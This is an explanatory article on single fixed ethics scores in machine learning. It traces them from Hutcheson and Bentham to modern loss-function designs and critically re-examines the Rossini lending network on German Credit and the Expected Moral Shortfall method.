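# Single Fixed Ethics Scores in Machine Learning: How They Are Built and Whether They Can Stand for Moral Judgement

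## What is an ethics score, and where does it sit in a machine-learning system?

An ethics score is a number that a system assigns to a decision or its outcome to represent how ethical it is. Such scores come mostly from machine ethics, the field whose researchers try to build moral considerations into software and robots. In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) compute one for decisions about loans and university admissions. A positive number means the decision is morally right, a negative number means it is wrong, and a number close to zero means it is morally grey. Names for these scores vary, and the *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) uses the term "ethical decision score" for one that might combine privacy, fairness and transparency.

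The ethical layer is the part of a system that computes an ethics score or applies ethical rules, and uses the result to change what the system learns or does. An ethical layer that only applies rules needs no score. A researcher can also score a system's decisions afterwards without changing them, and this needs no ethical layer.

Most ethics scores begin as several separate measurements. Suppose a bank's software rates each possible response to a loan application on fairness (v1) and on avoiding harm to the borrower (v2), both from 0 to 1. The simplest way to get one number out of two is a weighted sum:

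S = w1·v1 + w2·v2

Here w1 and w2 are weights, numbers saying how much one value counts against the other. Turning several measures into one number is called scalarisation, and the weighted sum is its plainest form. With two possible responses and two choices of weights, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Response | Fairness (v1) | Avoiding harm (v2) | S with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | S with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
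|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend the full amount | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Lend a smaller amount | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

With equal weights, the full loan scores higher. If more of the weight goes to avoiding harm, the smaller loan scores higher, even though nothing about the applicant has changed. If the weights add up to 1, the switch happens at w1 = 4/9, or about 0.44.

The weights determine how much of a gain on one value makes up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.3 on fairness and 0.7 on avoiding harm, a loss of 0.1 on avoiding harm cancels a gain of about 0.23 on fairness. Under fixed weighting, the designers choose the weights before use and apply them to every case, so this trade-off is the same for every applicant. The sum also doesn't show the ratings that produced it. Under equal weights, a third response rated 0.6 on both values would score 0.60, the same as the full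 loan, which is very fair and rather risky.

### Where a score can act

A score has an effect only when some part of the system uses it. This can happen in four main places, which differ in how deeply the score shapes what the system does.

The earliest is training. A machine-learning model contains many internal numbers, its network parameters, and training adjusts them to make some quantity small. That quantity is the loss function, and it usually measures how far the model's outputs fall from the right answers. A designer can add an ethics term to it:

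total loss = task loss + β × ethics loss

Rossini, Croce and colleagues (2020), in *Actionable Ethics through Neural Learning*, train a loan-approval network this way. The weight on the ethics term is β. When β is zero, the term vanishes, and as β grows, training gives up more task accuracy to lower the ethics loss. Any effect the score has ends up in the network's parameters, so the finished model need not compute the score again.

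A system can also use a score to check candidate actions before carrying one out. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a rule-based version called a governor, which allows or blocks each plan the system submits. A governor that uses scores would rate each plan and block those below a cut-off. Designers can also combine rules and scores, as in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), where a robot arm's governor uses both a continuous estimate of ethical risk and a check against explicit rules.

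An override acts after the system has made its choice. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes overrides from earlier restrictions using shields, which are filters that keep a learning system away from unsafe actions. One kind of shield removes impermissible actions before the system chooses among the rest. If the chosen action is unsafe, a post-shield replaces it with a safe default. In a variant, the system ranks the actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one, which keeps more of the system's own ordering. Aijaz and colleagues apply an override to finished classifications, flipping any that break a hard moral constraint, whatever the model had learned.

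Finally, the score can be a reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number after each, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings a higher total. If the ethics score is part of that number, the system learns to raise the score. Language-model developers use something similar, a reward model, which learns from preference judgements to give each answer one number. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the open question of whether designers can draw on several kinds of ethical guidance without finally reducing it all to a single reward.

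How accurate an ethics score must be depends on where the system uses it. A filter with a cut-off only has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so it is harmless to misjudge how far above the cut-off an acceptable action falls. When the score is a reward, the same error matters, because training pushes the system towards the highest-scoring actions, including those that score high by mistake.

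The word "layer" has two meanings here. In a neural network, layers are stages of calculation that feed into one another, and some of those stages can be the ethical part. Rossini and colleagues call the first block of their network an "ethics encoder"; it learns combinations of the input that bear on ethical consequences, and its parameters change along with those of the rest of the network. In robotics, the ethical layer is usually a separate module. The one in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) sits on top of an existing robot controller and can prevent or enforce an action. An engineer can unplug such a module to see what the robot does without it, but an ethics encoder can't be removed as cleanly because the later stages of the network learned to depend on it.

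### One decision, or a whole system?

Some numbers that look like ethics scores grade a system rather than a decision. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026), for example, tests a language model on a series of conflicts, each a choice between two activities, one of which serves the larger group. The model gets every conflict twice, with the order of the options reversed, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. One of the scores is the share of conflicts in which the model picked the larger group both times. A score of 0.7 would describe the model's tendency across the set, but it would not show whether a particular recommendation was right, or even whether favouring the larger group is the ethical choice.

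Counting how many individual decisions pass a test turns their scores into a score for the whole system. Rossini and colleagues judge each loan decision by whether its ethical profile lies nearer to a defined best case than to a defined worst case. The share of decisions that pass such a test is the system's ethical compliance, meaning compliance with the rules its designers wrote down. A system can reach 95 per cent compliance even if all its failures fall on the same small group of applicants.

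An ethics score can also cover a course of behaviour over time, which falls between a single decision and an overall rate. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises earlier ethical governors for judging only individual actions or short plans, and proposes "mechanical guilt", a running total of a machine's deviations from acceptable behaviour. A running total can detect a long series of small lapses, each too minor to trigger a check.

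### Where the weights come from

Designers can choose the weights themselves. If a user wants the system to favour consequences, Aijaz and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.8 for an action's consequences and 0.1 for each of two other kinds of moral consideration. They acknowledge that another user might reasonably choose different weights.

Designers can also derive weights from data and then freeze them. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) derives them from simulations, using how much each ethical measure varies across many situations; one version also starts from human judgements of importance. This spares people from inventing numbers, but variation is a questionable guide to moral importance. A measure may vary little because every simulated option treats people equally badly. Once the weights are frozen, the system applies them unchanged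 to every new case, as it would weights set by hand.

Weights can instead change while a system is in use. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* sketches an "orchestrator" that would select or blend separately learned behaviours depending on the situation, so the balance between ethical perspectives could shift from case to case. A system can also respond to context with fixed weights. Aijaz and colleagues let the boundaries between right, grey and wrong vary with the case, so the same score can receive a different verdict even though the trade-offs used to calculate it stay the same.

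### From moral arithmetic to Jeremy

The hope of calculating morality is about three centuries old. The subtitle of the first edition of Francis Hutcheson's *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) includes "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*.

Hutcheson took the public good that a person produces, M, to be the product of that person's benevolence, B, and ability, A:

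M = B × A

Virtue (B) is therefore the good someone does (M) divided by their ability to do good (A), or B = M/A. A rich donor with an ability of 100 who does 10 units of good gets 0.1. A poor donor with an ability of 5 who does 5 units gets 1, the maximum, since nobody can do more good than they are able to. If donors act partly for their own advantage, Hutcheson subtracts that interest (I) from the good done before dividing, so B = (M − I)/A.

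Hutcheson used this formula to grade a person. To choose between actions, he multiplied the quantity of happiness by the number of people who enjoy it and preferred "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". He added in a parenthesis that the dignity or moral importance of the people affected may make up for their number, but he gave no way to work out how much weight it should have.

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), replaced the algebra with a procedure. The value of a pleasure or pain depends on seven things:

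- its intensity
- its duration
- its certainty
- its nearness in time
- its chance of leading to more of the same
- its chance of not leading to the opposite
- the number of people it reaches

Bentham proposed judging an act by adding up the pleasures and pains it brings each person affected, then taking the balance across all of them. He thought people should keep this procedure in view and that their judgements would be more exact the closer they came to it, but he did not expect anyone to carry it out before every moral judgement.

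*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that computes a simplified sum of the pleasure and displeasure each action is likely to cause. For each action and each person affected, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, which the program converts to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2. The user also picks one of three likelihoods, which become 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

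Suppose one action would very likely be very pleasurable for Ann and somewhat likely be somewhat displeasurable for Bob. It scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. An alternative that would very likely be somewhat pleasurable for both scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so Jeremy recommends that one. The program's weights are implicit but fixed. Everyone counts equally, and "very pleasurable" is worth exactly twice "somewhat pleasurable". Turning words into numbers like this is still common. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an adjudicator rates the moral quality of arguments from 0 for "ethically untenable" to 1 for exemplary, and the ratings go into a weighted combination.

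Jeremy's makers thought a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it would do the arithmetic strictly and impartially. They saw a problem with the theory itself, writing that most ethicists believe it can allow violations of individual rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

That complaint reflects a long-standing division among moral theories. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. The best-known example is Bentham's utilitarianism, which measures results by happiness. Deontologists judge an act by whether it respects duties and rights, so some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do.

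Anderson and colleagues, who had built an ethics score themselves, moved to a theory with several duties, any of which a stronger one can sometimes override. They decided against giving each duty a weight and adding them up, because they thought linear weights were not expressive enough to capture how duties relate to one another. This early doubt about weighted sums led them to use machine learning to derive rules from cases instead.

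### What the number leaves out

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, split a machine's moral reasoning into three stages. The system first evaluates its options in light of whatever matters morally, then assesses which are permissible, and finally picks one. A score belongs to the first stage, but with a cut-off or a rule to pick the highest-scoring option, it can determine the result of all three.

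The running example is an automated moderator deciding whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. In one version, removing it earns 3 "moral points" and leaving it up earns 4. If any positive total makes an option permissible, both are permissible and leaving it up is preferable.

Another version uses three considerations. Removing the picture does well on protecting children, is neutral on the picture being in the public domain, and does badly on history. Leaving it up does badly on the first and well on the other two. If the favourable marks are counted, leaving it up wins by two to one. If each option is judged by its most decisive consideration, taken to be history for removal and the child's nakedness for leaving it up, both come out negative. A rule that requires two favourable marks permits only leaving it up,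 while a rule that treats any unfavourable mark as a veto permits neither.

These verdicts differ because of the method of combination, not the photograph, and the final number does not show which method was used. Baum and Slavkovik also point out that moral evaluation does not strictly require a single number, or any number at all, as long as it provides enough structure to sort permissible options from impermissible ones. Someone who receives only "4 against 3" can't tell that the case involved a child who is now an adult and might have views about the picture, or that a moderator with different priorities would have reached the opposite answer. The central question about ethics scores is what is lost when a number replaces the judgement, and whether the system can work acceptably without it.

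## How is an ethics score trained into a neural network?

The lending network that Rossini and colleagues built at PwC Italy and the University of Rome Tor Vergata is an early design that can be followed from a written moral rule to a reported result. The network sorts loan applications into low and high risk of default, and it must respect moral rules that its designers wrote in advance, rather than rules it learned from examples of good behaviour. The designers use these rules to label the training data, much as the bank's records already label each loan as repaid or not.

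### From a rule to an ethical signature

Rossini and colleagues call their rules truth-makers. Each truth-maker rates a possible decision about an applicant on benefit and on ethical risk. Ethical risk covers moral harms, such as unfairness to a minority, and is separate from the risk of default. Both ratings use a five-point scale: very low (0.1), low (0.25), mild (0.5), high (0.75) and very high (0.9).

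Their experiment uses two truth-makers. One of them, Motherhood Fostering, gives these ratings:

| Applicant | If classified low-risk | If classified high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, two or more dependants | Benefit very high, ethical risk very low | Benefit very low, ethical risk very high |
| Woman, one dependant | Benefit high, ethical risk low | Benefit low, ethical risk high |
| Man, two or more dependants | Benefit high, ethical risk mild | Benefit low, ethical risk mild |
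| Anyone else | Both mild (no rule applies) | Both mild (no rule applies) |

The other truth-maker, Cultural Inclusiveness, favours foreign workers. Both rules only ever favour the low-risk label, which here stands for granting the loan.

Each rating is a small probability distribution. A rating of "high" puts most of the probability on 0.75 and the rest on the neighbouring levels. When several rules apply to the same applicant, the system combines their distributions. The resulting set of distributions for one applicant and one decision is called the ethical signature.

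The designers fix two reference points to turn a signature into a verdict. The ethical optimum puts most of the probability on very high benefit and very low ethical risk, and the ethical minimum does the reverse. A decision complies if its signature is closer to the optimum than to the minimum. The reported figures suggest that a tie also complies.

If the distance measure treats benefit and risk alike, this test can't distinguish a serious moral conflict from a case with little at stake. A decision with very high benefit and very high ethical risk lies halfway between the two reference points, and so does a decision that is mild on both.

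### Four networks in one

The applicant's data first enter the ethics encoder, which has two layers. The encoder has no target of its own, so training adjusts it using errors passed back from the later parts of the system. Its output goes to two networks in parallel, the business expert and the ethics expert. The business expert learns to reproduce the label in the bank's records, without regard to ethics. The ethics expert learns to reproduce the ethical signatures, so that the system can estimate them for new applicants without applying the rules again.

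The last part, the ethics-aware network, takes the output of both experts and produces 50 probabilities, one for each combination of a decision (two options), a level of benefit (five) and a level of ethical risk (five). One, for example, is the probability of "low credit risk, very high benefit, very low ethical risk".

The loss function has the form already described:

L = LF + β·LE

LF measures how far the network's decisions are from the recorded ones. LE measures how far the 50 probabilities are from a target that the designers build from the recorded decision. They pair that decision with the optimum if it complies with the rules and with the minimum if it doesn't. In the experiments, β also acts on the benefit and risk probabilities in these targets, and a smaller β gives those probabilities less influence on training.

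If the records label a mother of two as high-risk, the target pairs "high-risk" with very low benefit and very high ethical risk. This trains the network to rate that decision as bad, but not to avoid it. Rossini and colleagues acknowledge that the ethics loss doesn't directly promote ethical decisions.

The designers smooth the recorded probabilities by an amount they control with a number α. In the records, one label has probability 1 and the other has probability 0, so without smoothing the other label could never be chosen. With two possible labels, smoothing replaces each probability d with (d + α)/(1 + 2α). At α = 0.1, the recorded label's probability drops from 1 to about 0.92 and the other's rises from 0 to about 0.08.

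The second is the decision policy, the rule that turns 50 probabilities into one answer. The unconstrained policy adds up all 25 probabilities for each decision and picks the larger total. The constrained policy counts only the combinations where benefit is high or very high and ethical risk is low or very low.

In the example of the mother of two, suppose the optimum places 90 per cent of its probability in the combinations that count, and the minimum places 1 per cent there. If the network reproduces its smoothed target, "high-risk" gets 0.92 × 0.01, or about 0.009, and "low-risk" gets 0.08 × 0.9, or about 0.07. The constrained policy therefore classifies her as low-risk, although the network gives that label only an 8 per cent chance. The unconstrained policy still classifies her as high-risk. Training thus gives the network some information about which decisions break the rules, but most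 of the change in those decisions comes from a filter applied at the end.

### The German Credit experiment

Rossini and colleagues tested the design on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans with 20 attributes each. Of these loans, 700 are labelled low-risk and 300 high-risk. They used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They tried four values of α and eight of β, and compared the results with those of an ordinary network without an ethical layer.

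Their measure of business performance is F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (how many of the network's labels for that class are right) with recall (how many true members of the class it finds), and the two classes count equally in the average. Ethical compliance is the share of decisions that pass the distance test. A third figure joins the two:

summary score = γ·F1 + (1 − γ)·compliance

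The number γ sets how much business performance counts. Rossini and colleagues report results at γ = 0.2, where one point of compliance counts as much as four points of F1. The last two columns below apply their formula with other values of γ.

| Network (α, β) | F1 | Compliance | Summary, γ = 0.2 | Summary, γ = 0.5 | Summary, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 66.4% | 77.8% | 75.5 | 72.1 | 68.7 |
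| Unconstrained (0.3, 0.5) | 63.1% | 79.6% | 76.3 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| Constrained (0.3, 0.1) | 60.6% | 85.1% | 80.2 | 72.9 | 65.5 |
| Constrained (0.1, 0.2) | 53.8% | 93.0% | 85.2 | 73.4 | 61.6 |
| Constrained (0.1, 0.5) | 41.2% | 100.0% | 88.2 | 70.6 | 53.0 |

The fully compliant network ranks first at γ = 0.2 and last at γ = 0.8. It falls below the ordinary network once γ exceeds about 0.47. Nothing in the experiment favours one value of γ over another, so which network is best depends on the designers' preference. The unconstrained policy raises compliance by less than two points, which fits the mechanism described above.

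Rossini and colleagues describe their result too favourably. In their table, the fully compliant network's F1 falls from 66.4 to 41.2, a drop of 25.2 points or 38 per cent, but their text gives the loss as less than 20 per cent. That figure may refer to the setting (0.1, 0.2), which loses 19 per cent. They also write that every configuration improves the trade-off, but the constrained network at (0.1, 0.01) scores 75.1 at γ = 0.2, slightly below the ordinary network.

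### A network that approves everyone

The figure of 41.2 per cent is what a program would score by labelling all 1,000 applicants low-risk. It would find all 700 good loans, and 70 per cent of its labels would be right, so its F1 for that class would be 2 × 0.7 × 1/(0.7 + 1), or 82.35 per cent. It would find none of the 300 bad loans, so its F1 for that class would be zero. The average of the two is 41.2 per cent.

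Such a program would also comply with the rules every time, since both rules only favour the low-risk label. The fully compliant network therefore almost certainly approved everyone, and a single line of code could match its summary score of 88.2 without any training.

A mistake in the data probably explains why two rules about parents and foreign workers led to this odd result. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the popular release of German Credit has the code for foreign workers reversed. The percentages in Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data* work out at 37 foreign workers among the 1,000 borrowers. With the code reversed, the other 963 are recorded as foreign, so a rule meant to help the 37 would have favoured the 963 instead.

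Rossini and colleagues put the compliance of the bank's own records at 70 per cent, which supports this reading. With the reversed code, 296 of the 300 high-risk labels break the foreign-worker rule, and compliance comes to between 70.0 and 70.4 per cent. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 109 women among the 300 borrowers in default, and Penn State's percentages add at most 46 men with enough dependants and four foreign workers. With the correct code, therefore, at most 159 labels could break either rule, and compliance would have been at least 84 per cent. This suggests that, on this dataset, the compliance figure mostly measured how many people the network approved.

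The motherhood rule also relies on bad data. The dataset records sex and marital status in a single column, and one of its codes covers both single men and women who are married, divorced or separated. *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, warns that sex can't be recovered from this column. The column for dependants takes only the values 1 and 2, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), and Penn State gives the underlying categories as "0 to 2" and "3 and more". The rule would therefore treat some childless women and some single men as mothers.

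Rossini and colleagues could hardly have known, because the corrected data appeared in late November 2019, a few months before their paper. Later researchers have less of an excuse, but *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still extracts gender from the same column.

Approving everyone would also lose money. Penn State assumes that a good loan earns 35 per cent and a bad one loses everything. On those terms, lending to all 1,000 applicants loses 5.5 per cent of the money lent. The dataset's original documentation, in a copy at WU Vienna, counts accepting a bad customer as five times worse than refusing a good one. That gives approving everyone a penalty of 1,500 units, compared with 700 for refusing everyone. Both calculations overstate the danger for a real bank. The bank had granted all the loans in the sample, but whoever assembled it deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than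 the bank normally had.

### What 100 per cent compliance means

A better dataset would fix the reversed code, but compliance would still mean only that no decision broke the rules the designers wrote. Neither rule covers transparency or data privacy, which Rossini and colleagues mention among the ethical issues in lending. The rules also leave out whether the borrower can repay, so a loan to a mother of two gets the top rating even if she defaults, which can do her serious harm. If the designers added a third rule against lending to people who will default, the network that approved everyone would fall from 100 to at most 70 per cent compliance, even though its decisions would be the same.

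Putting the moral preference into the risk label also misleads anyone who later reads "low-risk" as an estimate of repayment. A bank that wants to support mothers could instead predict defaults as accurately as possible and then lend to mothers on easier terms, and it would know what this policy cost.

The motherhood rule is also hard to reconcile with equal treatment. If a man and a woman have the same income, savings and credit history, and each has one dependant, refusing the woman a loan breaks the rule but refusing the man doesn't. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. *From Ethical Declarations to Provable Independence* (2025) also starts from an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field, but uses it for the opposite purpose. Its method identifies sensitive attributes and other features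 that reveal them, and makes loan decisions independent of both.

If loan officers have long undervalued mothers, a network trained on their decisions will do the same, and a rule that corrects for this may be justified. That argument is weaker here because the labels in German Credit record whether people repaid, not what a loan officer thought of them, though prejudice may have affected who got a loan in the first place. Supporting families is another possible reason for the rule, but it would apply to fathers too, and the rule does nothing for a father with one dependant.

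*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) describes several statistical tests of fairness. Demographic parity requires similar average predictions across groups. Equalised odds requires similar predictions across groups for people whose actual outcomes were the same. A network that approves everyone passes both, since men and women get the same answer. These tests would therefore not detect the unequal treatment in the rule at the setting with perfect compliance, and could detect it only at the milder ones. Rossini and colleagues don't break their results down by sex, and with this dataset a breakdown would mean little.

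### The case for tuning, and what came later

Rossini and colleagues argue that different contexts call for different trade-offs, which is why α, β and the decision policy are adjustable. They never recommend that a bank use the fully compliant network, and they describe the work as an early exploration. They also accept that ethical expectations differ between nations, communities and industries. These points are a fair answer to the complaint that F1 collapses at one extreme setting. Compared with the ordinary network, the setting (0.3, 0.1) raises compliance by 7.3 points and lowers F1 by 5.8 points, a trade-off some banks might accept.

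However, tuning only changes how strongly the rules count. A bank can adjust α and β to give the motherhood rule more or less weight, but doing so won't show that the rule is unfair or that the foreign-worker code is reversed. Tuning also doesn't settle who should choose the rules. Aijaz and colleagues, whose Expected Moral Shortfall scores similar decisions, say that serious real-world use would depend on ethicists to choose the parameters and decide which features of the data represent which moral values.

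The design has had little direct influence. The university's record of the paper by Rossini and colleagues lists three citations in the Scopus database. *Ethics by Design for Intelligent and Sustainable Adaptive Systems* (Squadrone, Croce and Basili, 2023), which shares two authors with that paper, returned to the idea. It kept the five-point scale, included a code release and reported that the method improved compliance in further tests.

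Adding a moral term to the loss is common, though the term is now usually a statistical measure of fairness rather than a set of hand-written rules. In *findr* (2026), a credit-risk model, the loss is the prediction error plus λ times a fairness penalty, where λ has the same role as β. The method produces models with different values of λ and compares them with a frontier, a curve of the best trade-offs found between accuracy and fairness. A bank can then see how much accuracy it would lose for each gain in fairness before choosing a model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) measures the cost of fairness in expected loan losses. For each approved loan, it multiplies the chance of default by the amount owed and the share of it the bank would lose. This suits a lender better than F1, which doesn't account for the size of a bad loan.

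*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) uses a similar summary score to choose its fairness penalties. The score is a weighted average of accuracy and fairness, and the user sets the weight. Both measures are first rescaled using a reasonable lower and upper bound for each. Rossini and colleagues skip this step, so a point of F1 and a point of compliance count as equal units in their formula, even though approving everyone guarantees 100 on one measure and 41.2 on the other. Rescaling would make the weight easier to interpret, but someone would have to choose the bounds.

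A penalty in the loss can't guarantee fairness, because training can still trade some fairness for accuracy. Troxell and colleagues therefore put a "fairness layer" at the end of the network, which replaces each batch of predictions with the closest set that satisfies a chosen fairness condition. Suppose two equally large groups have average approval scores of 0.7 and 0.5, and the condition allows a gap of 0.1. The smallest adjustment lowers every score in the first group by 0.05 and raises every score in the second by 0.05. Because the layer is in place during training, training adjusts the rest of the network to account for it. For small batches, where forcing every batch to comply would distort the predictions, a variant lets individual batches exceed the limit but brings the average gap within it over time.

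Unlike β, this layer guarantees that a lender's system will meet the stated condition. The modeller still has to choose the condition, and in the example two applicants with identical scores of 0.6 are moved to 0.55 and 0.65 because they belong to different groups. A lender could use this layer to guarantee parity between the sexes, or use Rossini and colleagues' constrained policy to follow the motherhood rule exactly, and could truthfully report full compliance in either case.

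*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) objects to fixing ethics at design time because people's ethical preferences differ, conflict and change with context. It proposes that systems reason about those preferences while in use, within firm legal and safety limits. A lending network trained on one set of rules can't do this. If the bank changes the motherhood rule, it has to relabel the data and retrain the network.

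## Can rival moral theories be given weights?

The 2020 lending network followed rules about particular borrowers, such as mothers of two. Aijaz and colleagues wanted a method general enough for loans, university places and medical resources, so they started from moral theories instead. Their method, Expected Moral Shortfall (EMS), gives each theory a weight, adds the weighted results into an ethics score, and then focuses on the cases that score worst.

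### Three theories in one sum

The score combines three ratings. The consequentialist rating covers how severe, useful and lasting an action's consequences are, the deontological rating covers the intention behind the action, and the virtue ethics rating covers the principles the action upholds or violates. Besides the consequentialist weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, Aijaz and colleagues suggest 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for healthcare. They associate the healthcare weights with principlism, an approach to medical ethics that reasons from a few general principles. This is an odd fit, because their scheme places principles under virtue ethics, which gets a weight of only 0.1.

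Suppose an action has good consequences (+0.5), comes from a bad intention (−0.6) and on balance upholds some principles (+0.2):

| Weights | Consequences | Intention | Principles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | +0.40 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.36 |
| Healthcare (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | +0.15 | −0.36 | +0.02 | −0.19 |

The action is right under the consequentialist weights and wrong under the healthcare weights, though the ratings are the same. If the weight on virtue ethics stays at 0.1, the verdict changes when the weight on consequences passes about 0.47.

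### Looking only at the worst cases

The other half of the method is expected shortfall, a measure from finance. It is the average result across a chosen share of outcomes, counted from the worst up, and investors use it to judge how badly they could do in a bad year. For example, five decisions with ethics scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.7 have an average of 0.14, which looks mildly good. The worst 40 per cent are the last two, and their average is −0.5.

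Aijaz and colleagues chose this measure because they think ethicists, like the designers of learning systems, care more about avoiding catastrophes than about achieving great successes. The measure is also practical because most cases in their data score near the middle, so a designer can correct only the worst few and leave most of the model's decisions alone. The share of cases to correct is θ. The shortfall is added to the loss function during training, with a weight, λ, that has the same role as β in the lending network.

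The weights given to the three theories still affect which cases fall into the worst group, so a user who moves weight from consequences to intention may correct decisions about different people.

### Grades as severity, income as principle

Someone has to choose how to turn a university applicant's file into moral ratings. The severity of a rejection is the average of the applicant's entrance-exam score and grades, on the reasoning that rejecting a strong student does more harm. The duration of the harm depends on grades and the university's rank, and it halves if the applicant has no research experience. "Principles upheld" is the average of exam score, grades, personal statement and reference letters. If the university rejected an applicant who passed its standard, "principles violated" is that applicant's overall academic score. "Intention" is the average of the personal statement and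 research experience.

Grades therefore enter every rating except intention. The consequentialism and virtue ethics ratings both mostly measure how well a student performs academically, even though the two are supposed to be rival theories, so moving weight from one to the other will often make little difference.

The loan ratings have different problems. Severity is the loan amount divided by the applicant's income. Intention is the purpose of the loan, with education and medical needs counting for more than personal ventures. This is the borrower's intention, but the decision being judged is the bank's. A deontologist would ask whether the bank is respecting its duties, which has little to do with why someone wants to borrow. "Principles upheld" is 1 for anyone who has never defaulted, 0.5 for a past defaulter with a high income and 0 for a past defaulter with a low income. Aijaz and colleagues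 mean this to reflect fairness and the bank's financial responsibility, though they stress that their mappings are not absolute. A lender may well have reason to worry more about the poorer defaulter, but it is hard to see why that person's loan upholds fewer moral principles.

### What happened to accuracy

The admissions data cover 770 applicants, including some artificial records that Aijaz and colleagues added to balance the outcomes. The loan data cover 32,582 applications. The baseline is an ordinary neural network. In the override, the moral verdict replaces the model's answer.

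| System | Accuracy, admissions | Accuracy, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no ethics term | 98.30% | 91.94% |
| EMS, θ = 0.05 | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| EMS, θ = 0.08 | 94.11% | 89.01% |
| EMS, θ = 1.0 | 58.16% | 79.46% |
| Override, most models | 57.86% | 69.46% |

A small θ lowers performance by about one percentage point on both datasets. Four of the five kinds of model get identical override results, as they should, since the model's own answer no longer affects them. The exception is the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its override rows show the same precision, F1 and one other figure on both datasets, probably because someone copied numbers from one table to the other.

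Accuracy seems to mean agreement with the original decisions. If so, the moral verdicts differ from the university's decisions about 42 per cent of the time. That is surprising, because the score is made mostly of grades, which the university presumably considered too. The placing of the cut-off may explain more of the difference than any moral insight does. On loans, the reported precision and recall imply that only about 22 per cent of applications have the positive label. A program that gave every application the other label would be right about 78 per cent of the time, so 79.46 per cent is a poor result and 69.46 per cent is worse than that baseline.

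### Four problems with the method

The formula for the ethics term is:

EMS = minimum over τ of [τ + 1/(1 − θ) × average of max(τ − S, 0)]

The last part measures how far each score S falls below a threshold τ, and is zero for scores above it. Both terms grow with τ, so the total keeps falling as τ is lowered and has no finite minimum unless something restricts τ. With the five scores above and θ = 0.6, the bracket equals 0.5 at τ = 0, −1 at τ = −1 and −10 at τ = −10.

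The formula that Aijaz and colleagues adapted doesn't have this problem. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) applies it to financial losses and subtracts the threshold from the loss. Raising the threshold increases one term and shrinks the other, and the minimum lies where they balance. Higher ethics scores are better, unlike higher losses, so the first τ needs a minus sign when the formula is applied to scores. The minimum for the five scores is then 0.5, which is the correct shortfall with its sign reversed. The missing minus sign may be only a misprint. If τ can take only the moral cut-offs that Aijaz and colleagues define separately, a minimum does exist, but it is always at the lowest cut-off allowed.

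The factor 1/(1 − θ) is also a problem because it divides by zero at θ = 1, yet the results include a row for θ = 1.0. The cause is probably a mix-up between two conventions. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the corresponding number is a confidence level strictly between 0 and 1, and a level of 0.95 picks out the worst 5 per cent. Aijaz and colleagues describe θ as the worst share itself, in which case the factor should be 1/θ, which equals 1 at θ = 1. The printed factor also rises only from 1.05 to 1.09 between θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.08, which doesn't obviously explain a fall of more than three points in admissions accuracy. The software may have used a different formula from the printed one.

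A more serious doubt is that the penalty may have no effect on what the network learns. Training adjusts each network parameter according to how a small change in it would change the loss. The ethics scores seem to come from the applicants' files before training starts, and nothing in the formula depends on what the network decides. If that is right, the penalty is a constant, and adding a constant to the loss doesn't affect training, however large λ is. An investor can reduce expected shortfall by choosing a different portfolio, because the losses depend on the portfolio. EMS as printed has no corresponding quantity that training can change. But the results vary with θ, so the program probably did something more than the formula describes, perhaps replacing the recorded decisions in the worst cases with the moral verdicts.

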